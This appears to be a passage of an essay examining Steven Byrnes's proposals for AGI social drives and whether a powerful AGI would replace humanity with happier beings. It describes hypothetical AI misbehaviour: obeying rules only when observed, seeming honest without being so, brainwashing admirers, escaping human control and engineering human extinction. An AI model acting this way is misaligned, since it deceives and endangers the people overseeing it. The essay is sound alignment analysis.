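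An AGI that took pride in respecting people's wishes would not drug them against their will. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who says that if we are trying to help some creatures and they really dislike how we are doing it, normal people would tell us to help them in a different way. Byrnes thinks they would say this because of Approval Reward.

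Pride would stop the AGI from replacing Ana, but it wouldn't change how the AGI represents her death. The AGI might be ashamed to kill her and still believe that a successor would make up for all the pleasure she lost. In this respect, Approval Reward is closer to McMahan's constraint against killing than to his account of what a victim loses.

Whether an AGI would accept replacing humans also depends on whom it admires. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. If an AGI admired people who look forward to our replacement, it might be proud to bring that about. Byrnes notes that programmers, unlike parents of teenagers, could choose whose approval the AGI wants. But this would leave the choice to AI companies, where some people may welcome our replacement.

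Programmers would have to build in Approval Reward deliberately, and nobody yet knows how. Byrnes argues that pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules is not enough, because the robot would learn to want people to notice it following them, and would break them when nobody could see.

A reader of *Social drives 2* doubted that the desire for approval explains why people punish those who break norms. The reader argued that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so something else must have started the punishment. Byrnes answered that it starts when people get in one another's way. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth is pressing their parents for sushi, Alice begins to see Beth as an enemy. Onlookers then learn that someone who is angry about something must care about it.

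This answer is awkward for Byrnes's own design, because he is inclined to leave Schadenfreude Reward out of an AGI by fixing its settings so that it sees everyone as a friend. (One commenter doubts that this would last, because he thinks friendliness and hostility come from the same processes.) If punishing wrongdoers begins with hostility, an AGI without hostility might refuse to kill people but have little motive to stop another AGI from killing them. Byrnes says an AGI does not need spite to fight bullies, since it can plan ahead and feel sympathy for their victims. But if the other AGI killed people painlessly and created happier ones, sympathy alone would give the first AGI no reason to object.

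### Whether pride survives extreme power

People mostly seek the approval of others who could catch them misbehaving. An AGI far more powerful than we are might not have to worry about being caught. Byrnes went back and forth on this problem for a long time and presents it as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist says that people behave well because they might be caught. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AGI could think of lies that nobody could detect. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash us into adoring it, then alter our brains so that we could adore it more than any human can now.

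The pessimist could go further, because creating new admirers may be easier than altering old ones. Successors designed to be happy and to adore the AGI would bring it more Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward than we do. Powerful people already surround themselves with flunkies, as Byrnes points out in *Social drives 2*, and a sufficiently powerful AGI could create its own.

The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to someone who cannot approve of them, such as a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. Byrnes finds, on examining his own honesty, that he worries about being caught in a lie even if the other person would hardly mind. Yet he happily disagrees with people in public when he is confident that he is right, knowing they will think less of him. So he mainly wants to be honest and correct. The optimist also mentions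 Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power for thirty years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble.

The pessimist replies that pride of this kind needs occasional contact with people who might disapprove, and that people's behaviour deteriorates in isolation or when they have unchecked power over others. *Social drives 2* partly supports both sides. Byrnes argues that people feel some reluctance to break a norm even when they are sure nobody will find out, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may feel anxious although he knows it cannot escape. But he traces this reluctance to past occasions when they did get caught. An AGI that kept learning for long enough without ever being caught might lose it.

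Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way. His example is Bob, who is proud of being a wine connoisseur. Bob may have taken up wine because people he admired were connoisseurs, or he may have loved wine first, come to admire others who loved it, and then become proud of being like them. Byrnes thinks pride that begins with a desire of one's own is more promising for AGI. An AGI that begins by wanting someone's approval will probably find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest.

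He suggests that honesty could start with a dislike of confusion. An AGI that enjoys understanding things might come to admire people who seek the truth, and then take pride in finding and sharing it.

It is less clear which desire could lead an AGI to take pride in letting people live. Sympathy is the obvious candidate, but an AGI might not become proud of its compassion. Byrnes suggests that people do because they learn how good it is to have compassionate friends, and an AGI might never need anyone's compassion. Even if it did become proud of its own, it might think that replacing us with happier beings would be the most compassionate thing it could do.

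### Whether the two drives can stay in balance

Even if an AGI has both drives, the pessimist worries that the desire for bliss will gradually win. The AGI might obey every norm of its time while slowly shifting the norms towards hedonium. Shiller's proposal for peaceful extinction shows how this could happen. The AGI could encourage people to have artificial children instead of biological ones and still take pride in never killing anyone. The optimist replies that an AGI with foresight would see where this was leading and disapprove.

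Byrnes also gives the optimist a more general argument. If Sympathy Reward is strong enough, the AGI cares only about bliss, and if it is weak enough, it has no effect, so some settings in between should do some good without overriding everything else. The pessimist mostly accepts this but notes that the argument is not conclusive.

The toy case shows how it might fail. Let *s* be the strength of Sympathy Reward, and suppose that killing the humans would cost the AGI 100 units of pride. On the lost-pleasure view, it spares them if

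900*s* − 100 < 500*s*

and so if *s* is below 0.25. Sympathy must also be strong enough to make the AGI useful. If it could cure an illness and give each human one more unit of pleasure, at a cost to itself of 10 units of effort, it will do so only if 100*s* is greater than 10, which means that *s* must be above 0.1. Any setting between 0.1 and 0.25 works. But suppose that the AGI later becomes able to create 10,000 successors. It then spares the humans only if 90,000*s* − 100 is less than 500*s*, so *s* must be below about 0.001. No setting now makes it both safe and useful.

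Byrnes could answer that someone too proud to lie usually doesn't consider how much he would gain by lying. This is true of some people, and if an AGI resembled them, the number of successors it could create would not matter. Whether it would resemble them seems more important than finding the right setting.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives based on virtue or duty need not resemble human ones, so long as the AI behaves safely in every dangerous situation it actually meets. Programmers could then try to instil an aversion to killing directly, without relying on pride or admiration. But the essay concedes that this does not answer every standard worry about such motives. An AI that also had long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that those motives did not rule out.

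A commenter on the 2026 post recommends making AIs risk-averse, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replies that once an AI can take what it wants without risk, it has no reason to care about our offers. Risk aversion would thus restrain an AGI only while seizing power remained risky, much as fear of failure would restrain a utilitarian considering whether to replace humanity.

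### Which motives Byrnes would choose

Byrnes currently favours a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AGI that wants to understand the dangers of superintelligent AI and tell people what it has found. He expects this plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse. For example, an AGI that mainly wanted to be a helpful assistant would tend to flatter the people it worked for. He also considers an AGI that would deal with the dangers itself. It would probably escape human control, and could then build whatever future it liked. His best plan for that case is to give the AGI a modified form of human social instincts, let it decide for itself, and hope for the best.

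If an AGI acted on its own, our survival could depend on how it represented Ana's death. A truth-seeking AGI would have less direct power over us, since it would only talk. But if it found the replaceability argument convincing, it would keep arguing for it, and it might be very persuasive.

Programmers might want to prevent this by permanently locking in some of the AGI's values. Byrnes sees a dilemma. If we do not lock in a value such as "torture is bad", we cannot predict what the AGI will want after its knowledge and technology have changed radically. But locking it in rules out moral progress, and the value may break down when the AGI understands the world in new terms. He leans towards leaving values open to change, as human values are now. A ban on replacing people would be especially hard to lock in, because programmers would have to define "replacing" for a world in which people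 might copy their minds or raise artificial children.

### How people and language models judge such cases

Byrnes supports his view of human motives by observing that normal people would not force others into experience machines. But the psychologist Lucius Caviola and his colleagues have found that people accept sacrificing animals for the greater good more readily than sacrificing humans. This suggests that people reason more like utilitarians about animals than about humans. It does not show what they think about replacement, since a sacrifice can benefit individuals who already exist, while a replacement benefits someone new.

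On Byrnes's theory, we may accept killing hens partly because they can't admire or blame us, so Approval Reward adds little to our sympathy for them. Simpler explanations include the common beliefs that animals matter less or that only people have a right to life. But if hens' inability to blame us is part of the reason, an AGI with human-like drives might treat us the same way once it no longer cared what we thought of it.

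Researchers could also put Ana's case to today's language models, but the answers would be weak evidence about brain-like AGI. Language models learn largely by imitating human writing, so they tend to behave as if they had something like Approval Reward, even though no programmer wrote it into a reward function. Byrnes says that an AGI trained mainly by reinforcement learning would not have it unless its programmers built it in. A chatbot might refuse to endorse replacing humanity only because most people who write about the subject oppose it, or endorse replacement because it is repeating a philosopher's argument.

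Pessimists add that this human-like behaviour will break down as language models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he does not expect language models to develop into AGI. A more direct test would be to train simple agents in a simulated world, rewarding them for the apparent happiness of others, and see whether they keep the individuals they start with or replace them with happier ones.
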